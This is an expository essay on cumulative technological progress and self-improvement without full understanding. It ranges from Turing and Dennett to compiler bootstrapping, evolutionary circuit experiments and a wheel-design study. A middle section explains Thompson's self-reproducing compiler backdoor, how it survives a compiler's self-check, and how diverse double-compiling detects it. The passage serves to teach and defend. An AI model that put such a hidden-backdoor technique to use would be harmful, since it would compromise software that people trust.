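# Cumulative technological progress and whether systems can improve their own design without fully understanding it

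## What it means to improve a design without understanding it

In cumulative technological progress, each generation starts from the tools and knowledge left by the last and adds to them. Computing depends heavily on this process. Programmers use old software to write new software, engineers design new chips on computers that contain older chips, and nobody understands all the layers at once. Since the first electronic computers, people have also asked whether a machine could improve its own design this way, building on parts that neither it nor its makers fully understand.

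A programmer has a program that takes forty seconds to match a list of orders against a list of customers. She runs a profiler, which records where the time goes, and finds that the program reads through the customer list again for every order. She replaces the list with a lookup table that leads straight to the right entry. She also turns on the speed setting of her compiler, which translates her code into instructions for the chip. The program now takes two seconds. She has never read the compiler's source code, and may not know that the compiler was probably itself compiled by an earlier version. She could not explain how the operating system shares out memory, or how the chip predicts which instruction will come next. She can still check, with a stopwatch and a set of test cases, that the new version is faster and gives the right answers.

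### Grades of understanding

The programmer understands some of these parts much better than others. She knows what the operating system does, such as giving her program memory on request. With the compiler, she also knows how to make a change that has a predictable effect. The speed setting has helped her programs before and she expects it to help again, though she could not say which of the compiler's many tricks is responsible. She knows why her own lookup table works. Reading through 10,000 customers for each of 10,000 orders can take 100 million steps, while building a table of the customers and then looking up each order's customer takes about 20,000.

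Knowing why helps when she wants to do something new. Her experience with the speed setting applies only to that setting, on the kind of program where she has seen it help. Her knowledge of the table lets her predict the effect of changes she has never tried. For instance, she can predict that the gain will nearly vanish for a shop with five customers, and that the table will cause trouble once it outgrows the computer's memory. This is causal understanding, which means knowing enough about why a design works to predict what a change to it will do.

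Watching a thing work, even for a long time, may not be enough to understand it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried.

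"Full prior understanding" means causal understanding of every part that bears on a change, before anyone makes the change. If a system needed that to improve itself, it would have to meet a standard that the programmer does not meet and hardly any working engineer does. Most of the serious disagreement is about a weaker claim that is much harder to dismiss, which is that an improver needs causal understanding of *some* parts, or that progress without it is slow and breaks easily.

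A way of checking results partly makes up for missing understanding. Turing gives the simple example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or draw numbers at random. Either method will eventually reach 81 (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81), and neither requires number theory, because anyone who can add and multiply can recognise the answer. An evaluator is whatever decides which changes to keep, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a market or a person. But an evaluator can't detect problems in anything it doesn't measure. If none of the programmer's test cases includes a customer with two accounts, her faster program could mishandle such customers and still pass.

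### What a system can improve

"Improve" is about as ambiguous as "understand". A system might improve its output, its own design, or the process by which it finds improvements. The programmer improved an output when she made the matching program faster, but she didn't change herself. If she had spent a month learning how the chip's memory works, she would have changed herself. If she had written a tool that tried hundreds of combinations of compiler settings overnight and kept the fastest, she would have changed how she looks for improvements, which could help with every program she writes afterwards.

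The same distinctions apply to AI systems, but explaining how requires a few terms. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The adjustable numbers inside it are its weights, and a large model has billions or more. A training program sets the weights by running the model on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, repeating this process an enormous number of times. People write the training program and understand its steps, but they understand far less about what the finished weights do. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training models and running experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example several hundred software bugs to fix, and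 it often serves as the evaluator.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. Developers build an agent, which can work through a task in many steps, by surrounding the model with ordinary software called a scaffold, made up of prompts, tools, memory and control code.

Self-improvement is a change a system makes to its own design that raises its performance. An agent that fixes a bug in a customer's software has produced a good output, but it has not changed its own design. It could improve itself by editing its scaffold to rerun the tests after every fix, or by helping to train new weights for itself. Recursive self-improvement also requires the change to make the system better at finding the next improvement. If the agent gave itself a tool for reading scanned invoices, it would handle invoices better but be no better at finding further edits. An edit that helped it work out why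 earlier edits had failed would make it better at finding them.

Turing noticed a puzzle in the idea of a machine that changes its own rules. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, which seems to leave no room for them to change. He answered that these complete rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which are valid for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change beneath it. On this view, a program can rewrite much of itself while a fixed core does the rewriting. Some of the changeable rules could govern the machine's own reasoning, such as a rule to drop a method once another has proved quicker, and Turing thought the machine might produce such rules itself. In doing so, it would change how it finds improvements. He did not discuss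 whether a machine could safely replace the core as well.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

The dispute over whether machines can do anything like this is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed. Its best-known description began as an account in French by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it the next year and added long Notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

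Taken strictly, that last phrase rules out a machine that finds an improvement its makers could not have spelled out. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a separate complaint, that reasoning machines lacked all initiative. Such a machine "cannot find its own problems", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language of AI. If a machine found new solutions, but only to problems that people had set, it could overcome Lovelace's objection but not Peirce's.

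Turing answered Lovelace by pointing out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, able to imitate any other digital computer if it had enough storage and speed. So if any such computer could learn, the Engine could in principle have learned too. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. This reply is correct but limited, because a machine can surprise a careless observer without improving at anything. Turing himself did not expect it to silence his critic.

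Turing's proposal for a learning machine is the stronger answer. He guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need about fifty years, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then teaching it. He hoped the child's mind would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

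Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He likened this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to run faster than evolution, in part because the experimenter need not rely on random changes. An experimenter who can "trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a change that would fix it. In this scheme, causal understanding speeds up the search, but the search can begin without it.

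Turing accepted that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, yet able to some extent to predict its behavior. A teacher who can only reward and punish passes on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child who had to discover a poem that way would be punished many times. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a simple language for giving orders. He taught one child machine "a few things", but thought his method too unorthodox for the trial to count as a real success.

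Turing also expected machines to work on themselves. He wrote that in the near future a machine might help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, or modify its programs after observing the results of its own behaviour. To predict the effect of a change, a machine needs something like causal understanding of itself, but to adjust its programs after observing results, it needs only a way to evaluate those results.

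Turing also compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas, one idea eventually yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, counting itself. When *k* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 for *k* = 0.5 and 10 for *k* = 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical, an idea close to what the statistician I. J. Good later called an "intelligence explosion". He offered no evidence that one could, and classed the analogy among "recitations tending to produce belief".

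### Darwin's critic and Dennett

A Victorian critic of Darwin raised the same issue about living things. He complained that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that a perfect and beautiful machine can come about although "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a strange inversion of reasoning.

The attack's authorship is less clear than the usual citation suggests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin’s “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), credits it to "MacKenzie 1868". MacKenzie's full name was Robert Mackenzie Beverley, and according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley* he published on Darwinian theory anonymously. The cited book, Beverley's *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, is dated 1867. Dennett's earlier *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995) credited the same words to an anonymous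 magazine review of February 1867.

Dennett accepted the critic's description but not the outrage. Natural selection does make excellent machines without knowing how, and he thought Turing had found a matching inversion in computing, where a perfect machine need not know what arithmetic is. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people, many with mathematics degrees. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing saw that the work did not require that knowledge. Dennett finds the same thing in nature. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the host's eggs out of the nest, without understanding why this helps. The food sieve of a caddis fly larva resembles a lobster trap, and the reasons for the two designs are similar, but nobody ever had the reasons for the sieve in mind.

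This view has become known as "competence without comprehension", a phrase Dennett himself uses with some reserve. He argues that as competence grows, it becomes less convincing to insist that there is no comprehension at all, and he sees no principled point at which understanding begins. That fits the programmer, who understands only parts of her tools, and some of those better than others.

Evolution shows that designs can improve with no understanding anywhere in the process, but it is weaker evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because it took billions of years and the organisms did not plan the changes. Dennett's example of the straightedge is closer to engineering. Toolmakers make each straightedge using an earlier one, in a chain that goes back to some crude first specimens. He calls this "nonmiraculous bootstrapping", where bootstrapping means using a simple working version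 of a tool or system to build a better one. Over time the tolerances became very fine, and by the 1960s toolmakers could plot the remaining errors in a precision surface with their height magnified a million times. Dennett gives such representations much of the credit for efficient, foresighted design. He adds that people can also evaluate their methods of evaluation, which natural selection cannot do. On his account, then, the process also produces understanding, which then makes the process faster.

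Turing and Dennett could make their arguments without saying how much of this a machine could do for itself, or how quickly. How does inheritance in computing let people build on tools and designs they only partly understand? Can a system use that inheritance to improve its own design, or even its way of finding improvements? If so, what does that imply about how soon highly capable AI will arrive?

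## How computing tools are used to build their successors

The chain of earlier versions behind the programmer's compiler needs a starting point, because a new language has no compiler. Compiler writers solve this problem by bootstrapping.

### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A compiler translates programs from one language into another and is itself written in a third, which may be the same as one of the other two. Since the early 1960s programmers have drawn this as a letter T, with the language the compiler reads in the left arm, the language it produces in the right arm, and the language it is written in at the foot. A compiler can run only when its foot holds machine code, the numeric instructions that a particular kind of chip carries out directly. If the foot holds any other language, another compiler must first translate the compiler's text into machine code. In the diagram,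 the foot of the first T fits against the left arm of a second T that already runs. The result is a new T with the same two arms as the first and machine code in its foot.

Suppose the programmer invents a language called Plum, and already has a working compiler for C, an older language.

1. She writes a small compiler in C. It reads only the simplest parts of Plum, and the code it produces is slow. Its T has Plum on the left, machine code on the right and C in the foot. The C compiler replaces the C with machine code, and the small compiler runs.
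2. She writes a fuller compiler in Plum itself, using only the parts of Plum that the small compiler can read. This one produces fast code, but so far it is just a text, with Plum in its foot.
3. The small compiler translates the fuller one. The result runs and produces fast code, but it is slow itself, because the small compiler produced its instructions.
4. The fuller compiler translates its own text. The letters on the T are the same as in step 3, but the machine code in the foot is now fast.

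She no longer needs the small compiler. To add a feature to Plum, she implements it in the compiler's source code, using only what the current compiler accepts, and then recompiles. The next version of the source code can use the new feature.

Repeating step 4 tests the compiler. The compilers from steps 3 and 4 run at different speeds but have the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. If a second self-compilation produces a file that differs from the first by even one bit, there is probably a mistake somewhere. Once the files match, recompiling again won't make the compiler any faster. After this one speedup, any further gain has to come from someone editing the source code. This falls short of recursive self-improvement because a faster compiler is no better at finding the next optimisation, although it does shorten the wait for the person looking for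 one.

The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth and his assistants bootstrapped a compiler for his language Pascal, which he published in 1970. Wirth recalls in *50 Years of Pascal* that they wrote the compiler in Pascal and planned to translate it by hand into Fortran, the main scientific language of the time. They put a good deal of work into the translation, but it was "a great failure" because Fortran had no records, a way of grouping related pieces of data. They tried again with a local language called Scallop, and one team member finished the translation at home in about two weeks. The compiler's source code used only a subset of Pascal, according to *The CDC 6000 Pascal Compiler*, and the team extended the compiler to the full language once it could compile itself. They then discarded the Scallop version, which they had never meant to keep.

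An anonymous 1959 memo, *The Compiler in LISP*, explains that the compiler was written in LISP rather than the machine's assembly language (a symbolic form of machine code) because changes, particularly major ones, were easier to make in LISP.

A compiler written in the language it compiles is also easier to move to a new computer. The U.S. Navy's electronics laboratory in San Diego developed one called NELIAC in 1958. Huskey (1962), in *Machine Independence in Compiling*, wrote that its text had "always" been in NELIAC. The usual histories describe a simplified first version in assembly language, so Huskey may have left out an early version that the team discarded. The compiler soon ran on the laboratory's Countess computer, as a Countess code program that translated NELIAC into Countess code.

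*Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* (Masterson, 1960) describes how the NELIAC compiler was moved from the Countess computer to the CDC-1604. The Countess compiler first generated a version of itself that still ran on the Countess but produced code for the 1604. That second compiler then generated a third, which both ran on the 1604 and produced code for it. Other moves were harder. The Datatron 220 worked in decimal digits and gave programs no access to binary digits, so the team had to do part of that move by hand. Huskey estimated that moving the compiler to a new computer could take one person up to six months.

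### The same loop in hardware and in research

Chips have a similar history. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processors of 2024 have 208 billion, far too many to draw. Engineers instead describe in text what the circuit should do. Design software, some of which now uses AI models, converts the description into logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires, and simulates the result before manufacture. This software runs on chips of an earlier generation, and when it moves to the new chips it runs faster and can handle larger designs. Wirth saw the resemblance to programming, and in the 1990s he designed Lola, a language for describing circuits, modelled on one of his programming languages.

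This cycle is slower for hardware than for software. A compiler writer can recompile in minutes and discard a bad result at no cost, while a new chip takes months to manufacture, and a mistake may mean paying to manufacture it again. Chip designers therefore put a lot of effort into simulation, which is a cheaper way to evaluate a design than manufacturing it.

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed applying the idea to research itself. His report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated problem-solving ability as a property of a system made up of a person and their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote much more slowly, and he argued that if all pencils were like that, people would organise their thoughts differently too. He wanted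 to begin by building computer tools for the people who build computer tools, since helping them would speed up the rest of the programme. His laboratory did this, and by 1968 it could demonstrate a system with a mouse, linked documents and shared editing, which the staff used in their own work.

Engelbart's plan is closer to recursive self-improvement than a self-compiling compiler is, though the system improving itself is a group of people with their tools. Engelbart could not say how large the gain would be. Wirth (1985), in his Turing Award lecture, describes a smaller case and gives some of the times involved. At Stanford in the 1960s he needed to write a compiler for the new IBM 360 and disliked the languages available on it, so he invented PL360 just for this job. He defined it in a couple of weeks and wrote a compiler for it on a different computer within four months, and a student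 took about as long again to move it to the IBM. Wirth thought PL360 sped up the main project "considerably", but nobody knows how long the project would have taken without it. He had expected to throw PL360 away afterwards, but programmers elsewhere adopted it, and it inspired similar languages for other machines.

### Using a layer without knowing its inside

Wirth first encountered compilers as a graduate student at Berkeley, in a group that was improving NELIAC. He found the NELIAC compiler "a most intricate mess", and the whole subject "1 percent science and 99 percent sorcery". Programmers had already used the compiler to build its successors on several computers, so bootstrapping evidently did not require tidy code or a full understanding of it. But the mess made the compiler hard to improve. Wirth concluded that programmers should divide programs the way engineers divide circuits,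 into parts with few connections between them, so that someone could understand one part at a time.

An interface specifies what one part of a system can request from another, in what form, and what it will get back. A programmer who calls a sorting routine needs to know only that it takes a list and returns it in order. Whoever maintains the routine can switch to a faster method, and the programmer's code will speed up without any work on her part, provided that it relied only on what the interface specifies.

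Huskey designed a compiler around an interface of this kind. Its early stages translated a program into an intermediate language for an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and unlimited accumulators, which hold the results of arithmetic. A final stage turned this into code for a real computer, adding instructions to store results elsewhere if that computer had only one accumulator. The early stages did not depend on the real computer, so a new computer needed only a new final stage. This approach saves more work as the number of languages and computers grows. If three languages share the intermediate language, supporting them on four computers takes seven parts (3 + 4) instead of twelve separate compilers (3 × 4).

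The Pascal team later did the same with an imaginary machine whose code became known as P-code, which did much to spread the language. Wirth regretted not designing P-code more carefully, since he had not foreseen how many people would depend on it.

An interface can also hide information that a later improvement needs. Huskey had his intermediate language describe an imaginary computer without limits so that no useful information would be lost in translation. If it had described a machine with one accumulator, it would have been difficult for the final stage to make use of the others on a machine with many. Designers can only protect against the needs they foresee, though, and an interface is hard to change once many programs rely on it.

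Dividing a design into parts also protects finished work. The American social scientist Herbert Simon explained this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and whenever he puts down an unfinished one, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unfinished subassembly.

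Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a whole watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora finishes a ten-part subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 times in 100, and needs 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final). When each step succeeds with probability *q*, getting *n* successes in a row takes an average of (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *q*) steps. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so he works roughly 2,000 times faster. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000 times.

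Software builders benefit from stable layers in the same way, because a failed attempt at a new program leaves the compiler and operating system beneath it intact. Hora's stable subassemblies are a given in the story, but in a real design someone has to find where to divide the system into such parts. The NELIAC compiler shows that a program can work for years without anyone having found those divisions.

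### What it would cost to start again

One way to estimate how much of today's software is inherited is to calculate the cost of replacing the inherited part. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou did this in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. They used data on which open-source packages companies build into their products and which ones run on public websites. They applied a standard engineering formula to the number of lines in each package to estimate the labour needed to rewrite it, then priced that labour at programmers' wages.

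By one estimate, writing all the widely used open-source packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses a package had to write its own copy, the total would be about $8.8 trillion. Without open-source software, firms would have to spend an estimated 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

The larger figure probably overstates what firms would lose, since many of them would buy a commercial product, share the cost with others or do without. It also prices the labour of retyping existing designs and captures little of the cost of working them out. It leaves out other things that firms inherit, such as their own old code. Society could replace the whole stock for $4.15 billion, which is less than many companies spend on research in a year. The saving is enormous because the same work does not have to be done thousands of times.

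### Behaviour that appears in no source code

Whoever inherits a tool also inherits faults they cannot see. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how far this can go. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, began with a harmless example. C programmers write a backslash and a letter to represent a character that does not print. Thompson wanted to add \v for the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. The C compiler was itself written in C, and the obvious line to add to its source code would define \v as \v. The existing compiler would reject that line because it had no entry for \v. So Thompson wrote 11 instead, compiled the compiler and installed the result. He could then replace the 11 with \v, and the new compiler accepted it.

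The number 11 no longer appears in the compiler's source code. It is only in the machine code, and each compiler passes it on to the next. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen."

He then used the trick to build a backdoor. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and insert code that accepted a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's text would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a compiler, it inserted both changes into the output. To do this, the inserted code has to reproduce its own text, which a program can do if it stores that text as data. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and restored the clean text. From then on, compiling the clean text produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

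Thompson later gave the code to a programmer who asked for it. Cox (2023), *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, describes it as 99 lines plus a 20-line script, in files dated June 1975. Russ Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. From clean source code, an uncompromised compiler produced a 10,724-byte file, and the compromised one produced a 12,918-byte file. After one more round of compilation, the compromised compiler also reproduced itself bit for bit. It would therefore pass the test of compiling itself twice and comparing the results, since that test shows only that a compiler is consistent with itself.

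In the 1970s Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to take a copy of his compiler, which contained code that reproduced itself whenever the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time, which was due to a bug. They tinkered until the reproduction stopped, apparently without finding out what had been going on. Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would end cumulative progress in software.

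### Checking an inherited compiler

A better answer uses a second compiler to check the first. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested it in a few sentences, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) developed it into a method with a formal proof. In the version Cox describes, an unrelated compiler B that can read the same language compiles the source code of the suspect compiler A, producing a new program, A2. Then A and A2 each compile A's source code again, and the tester compares the two resulting files.

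A and A2 differ as machine code because different compilers produced them. But if A has no backdoor, both implement the same source code, so their outputs should match bit for bit. If A carries Thompson's backdoor, it will insert the backdoor into its output, while A2 will not, because A had no part in making A2. The outputs will then differ, so the tester will know something is wrong without understanding any of the instructions in them. The method fails only if B carries a matching backdoor, and the defender can guard against this by choosing B after the attack or by writing a slow, simple compiler for the purpose.

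The comparison works only if the same input always gives the same output, which takes effort in practice. In Cox's experiment, two files differed at first only because the compiler had stored the source file's name in them. Dates and user names cause similar problems. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including a small LISP compiler that contained a malicious change and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Several attempts on GCC failed unexpectedly, and he and a colleague had to work out why.

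A match proves only that the machine code corresponds to the source text. Wheeler stresses in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the text may contain defects or malicious code, which someone has to find by reading it. People therefore still need to understand the program, but they can do so by reading source text, which programmers do every day, instead of machine code, which they hardly ever read. Many attackers use simpler methods than Thompson's. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, and the security firm FireEye estimated that it had put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

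Another remedy is to stop inheriting machine code that nobody can inspect, and rebuild everything from source code. The Go language does this in part: each version of its compiler builds from an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Users must still trust the C compiler. Projects for bootstrappable builds go further by starting with a program small enough for a person to check by hand. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat the process until they have a C compiler and then everything else. In 2022 Guix, a complete operating system, became able to build itself from a starting program of 357 bytes. Wheeler also lists a C toolchain, published by Laurent Huberdeau in January 2026, that starts from the standard Unix command shell.

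The two remedies work well together. GNU Mes, a small compiler in the Guix chain, was bit-for-bit identical when its developers built it on three different systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the compilers were all related and the systems shared many components.

The 357-byte program still needs a processor, which the chain does not build. Wheeler thinks his method could apply to chips in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and suppliers often forbid chip designers to look inside the components they license. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor containing sabotage that a single employee at a chip factory could add. Such an attack may need as few as one extra gate.

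## How designs improve through combination, copying and selection

Compiler writers and chip designers usually have a reason for each change they make, even when they don't understand everything it depends on. Two computer experiments from the early 2000s show how far designs can improve without such reasons. In both, a program changed designs at random and favoured those that did better on a fixed set of tasks.

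### Circuits made of circuits

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues that new technologies are combinations of older ones. In 1912 engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with existing components to make an amplifier. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and the two, combined with other parts, led to radio broadcasting. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tried to reproduce this kind of growth with logic circuits, whose behaviour a computer can calculate exactly.

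Their program started with a single part, the NAND gate. It has two inputs and one output, each of which is 1 or 0, and the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Every other logic circuit can be wired from NAND gates. For instance, sending the same signal into both inputs gives NOT, which swaps 1 and 0, and a NAND followed by a NOT gives AND. The program also had a list of needs, from NOT up to adding two 8-bit numbers (a bit is one binary digit). Each need was a truth table, which gives the correct outputs for every possible set of inputs. The program then repeated these steps:

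1. It draws up to twelve parts at random from the gates and circuits it already has.
2. It wires them together at random, without loops.
3. It compares the new circuit's truth table with the needs on the list. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to some need than the existing circuits do, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost, which depends on the number of parts.
4. It seals the new circuit into a single part, which replaces the circuit it has beaten wherever that one was in use. Later steps can draw the sealed circuit like any other part.

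A sealed circuit is stable in the way Hora's subassemblies were, though here nobody planned where to divide the design. The program also kept circuits that were only partly right. One of them, TECH-712, was meant to add two 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit of the answer wrong. A later circuit combined TECH-712 with extra wiring that corrected the error.

Within 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours of computing, the program had produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers, check whether two 4-bit numbers were equal, and tell whether an odd number of eight inputs were 1, though not necessarily all in the same run. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that progress was uneven, with little happening for long stretches until a useful part appeared and several others quickly followed. One such part was the full adder, which handles one column of a sum by adding two bits and the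 carry from the previous column to give a digit and a new carry. A full adder might appear after about 32,000 steps, with adders for 2-, 3- and 4-bit numbers soon after.

Improvements also made older parts obsolete. When a circuit with fewer components replaced an older one, parts used only in the old circuit dropped out of use, and sometimes their own parts did too. Chance early discoveries could also shape later designs for a while. In some runs, the program found a circuit for "if A then B" before it found one for NOT, and built many later circuits from it until parts with fewer components gradually replaced it.

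The program never produced an 8-bit adder in the basic design, but it did so within 64,000 steps once Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those they thought useful for building adders. With the full list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. The shorter list led to faster progress in one direction, but without the broad library of parts that a long and varied list produced.

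Arthur and Polak showed how unlikely an 8-bit adder is by counting the alternatives. A circuit with 16 inputs and nine outputs has a truth table with 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows and 589,824 entries, each of which can be 0 or 1. Only one of the more than 10 to the power 177,554 possible tables is correct addition. This count somewhat overstates how unlikely the adder is, because simple, regular functions need few parts and random wiring produces them much more often than irregular ones.

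Better evidence is that when Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the short list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. When they set random truth tables as goals, the program often failed to reach them, and random tables were also less effective as stepping stones. The method depends on problems whose complicated solutions repeat simpler patterns, as an 8-bit adder repeats the full adder eight times.

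The program contained no theory of addition, but its makers had one and knew that a full adder was a useful step towards an 8-bit adder, so they put it on the list. In doing so, they built into the evaluator some of the understanding that an engineer would have used to design the circuit.

### Programs that mutate

*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, published by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues in 2003, describes a similar test with a different way of producing changes. The test used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for computing time. Each run began with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not compute any logic function. Programs that evolved such functions ran faster and so left more copies. Harder functions brought larger speed increases, from a factor of 2 for NOT to a factor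 of 32 for EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match.

EQU is hard to reach from the starting program. It needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and each population produced only some ten or twenty million programs.

When all nine functions earned a bonus, programs that could compute EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When only EQU earned a bonus, they evolved in none of 50, even though these populations produced more different programs on average. In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing. EQU evolved in 124 of these (34%), and at least once for every combination of missing bonuses.

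Arthur and Polak's program made no progress without the full adder, whereas in Avida no particular simple function was essential, as long as enough others earned a bonus. The 23 successful lines took between 51 and 721 steps, counting only those in which a program differed from its parent. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of them left it unable to compute EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

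Some useful mutations were harmful when they first occurred. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared stopped the program from computing NAND and cut its fitness (its expected rate of reproduction) by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program with EQU, it could no longer compute EQU. Two other populations went through a similar harmful step. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have eliminated these programs, but in Avida a few weak ones survived long enough to mutate again.

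Lenski and colleagues chose a complex function that could be built from simpler ones, and they rewarded the simpler ones. One might object that this biased the experiment towards success, but they answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly these conditions. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves a practical question open for technology, because an inventor cannot always tell whether a hard problem has useful intermediate steps. Arthur thinks radar might not have developed without radio, which people wanted for its own sake.

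Arthur and Polak's program made new designs by joining finished parts from a shared library, while Avida's programs reproduced alone, without exchanging parts. Both experiments reached complicated designs only when simpler designs along the way were already worth keeping.

### The wheel experiment

People who improve tools understand at least a little about them, unlike a circuit-wiring program or a population of mutating programs, so it is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from understanding. Many researchers credit human tools mainly to our ability to reason about causes. Others, including the anthropologist Robert Boyd, think that even a traditional bow has too many interacting features for its makers to work out. They think people mostly copy what works, some make small changes, and later people copy the changes that turn out well.

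In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this view with a wheel that rolled on its axle down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be moved to any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. Participants tried to make the wheel as fast as possible. They chose a setting on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights, and a timer measured the descent.

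Two things determine its speed. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin and depends on how far the mass lies from the axle. If a weight is twice as far out, it contributes four times as much. Ignoring friction, a balanced wheel of mass *m* and moment of inertia *I*, rolling on an axle of radius *r*, reaches a speed *v* after dropping a height *h*, where

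*v*² = 2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Moving the weights inwards reduces *I* and makes the wheel faster. The other factor is the centre of mass. If the top weight, or the one on the downhill side, sits further out than the weight opposite, the wheel is inclined to tip forwards and gets a better start. But moving a weight outwards also increases the moment of inertia, so the two effects pull against each other. The best wheels have their weights close to the axle except for the top one, which sits somewhat further out.

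The participants were French university students in 14 chains of five, and each had five trials. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the last two settings the previous person tried and the resulting speeds. Participants earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's first two, so they had a reason to pass on something useful.

The wheels' average speed on each participant's last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, cutting the time to cover a metre from about 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved more than 70% of the improvement still possible after the first person.

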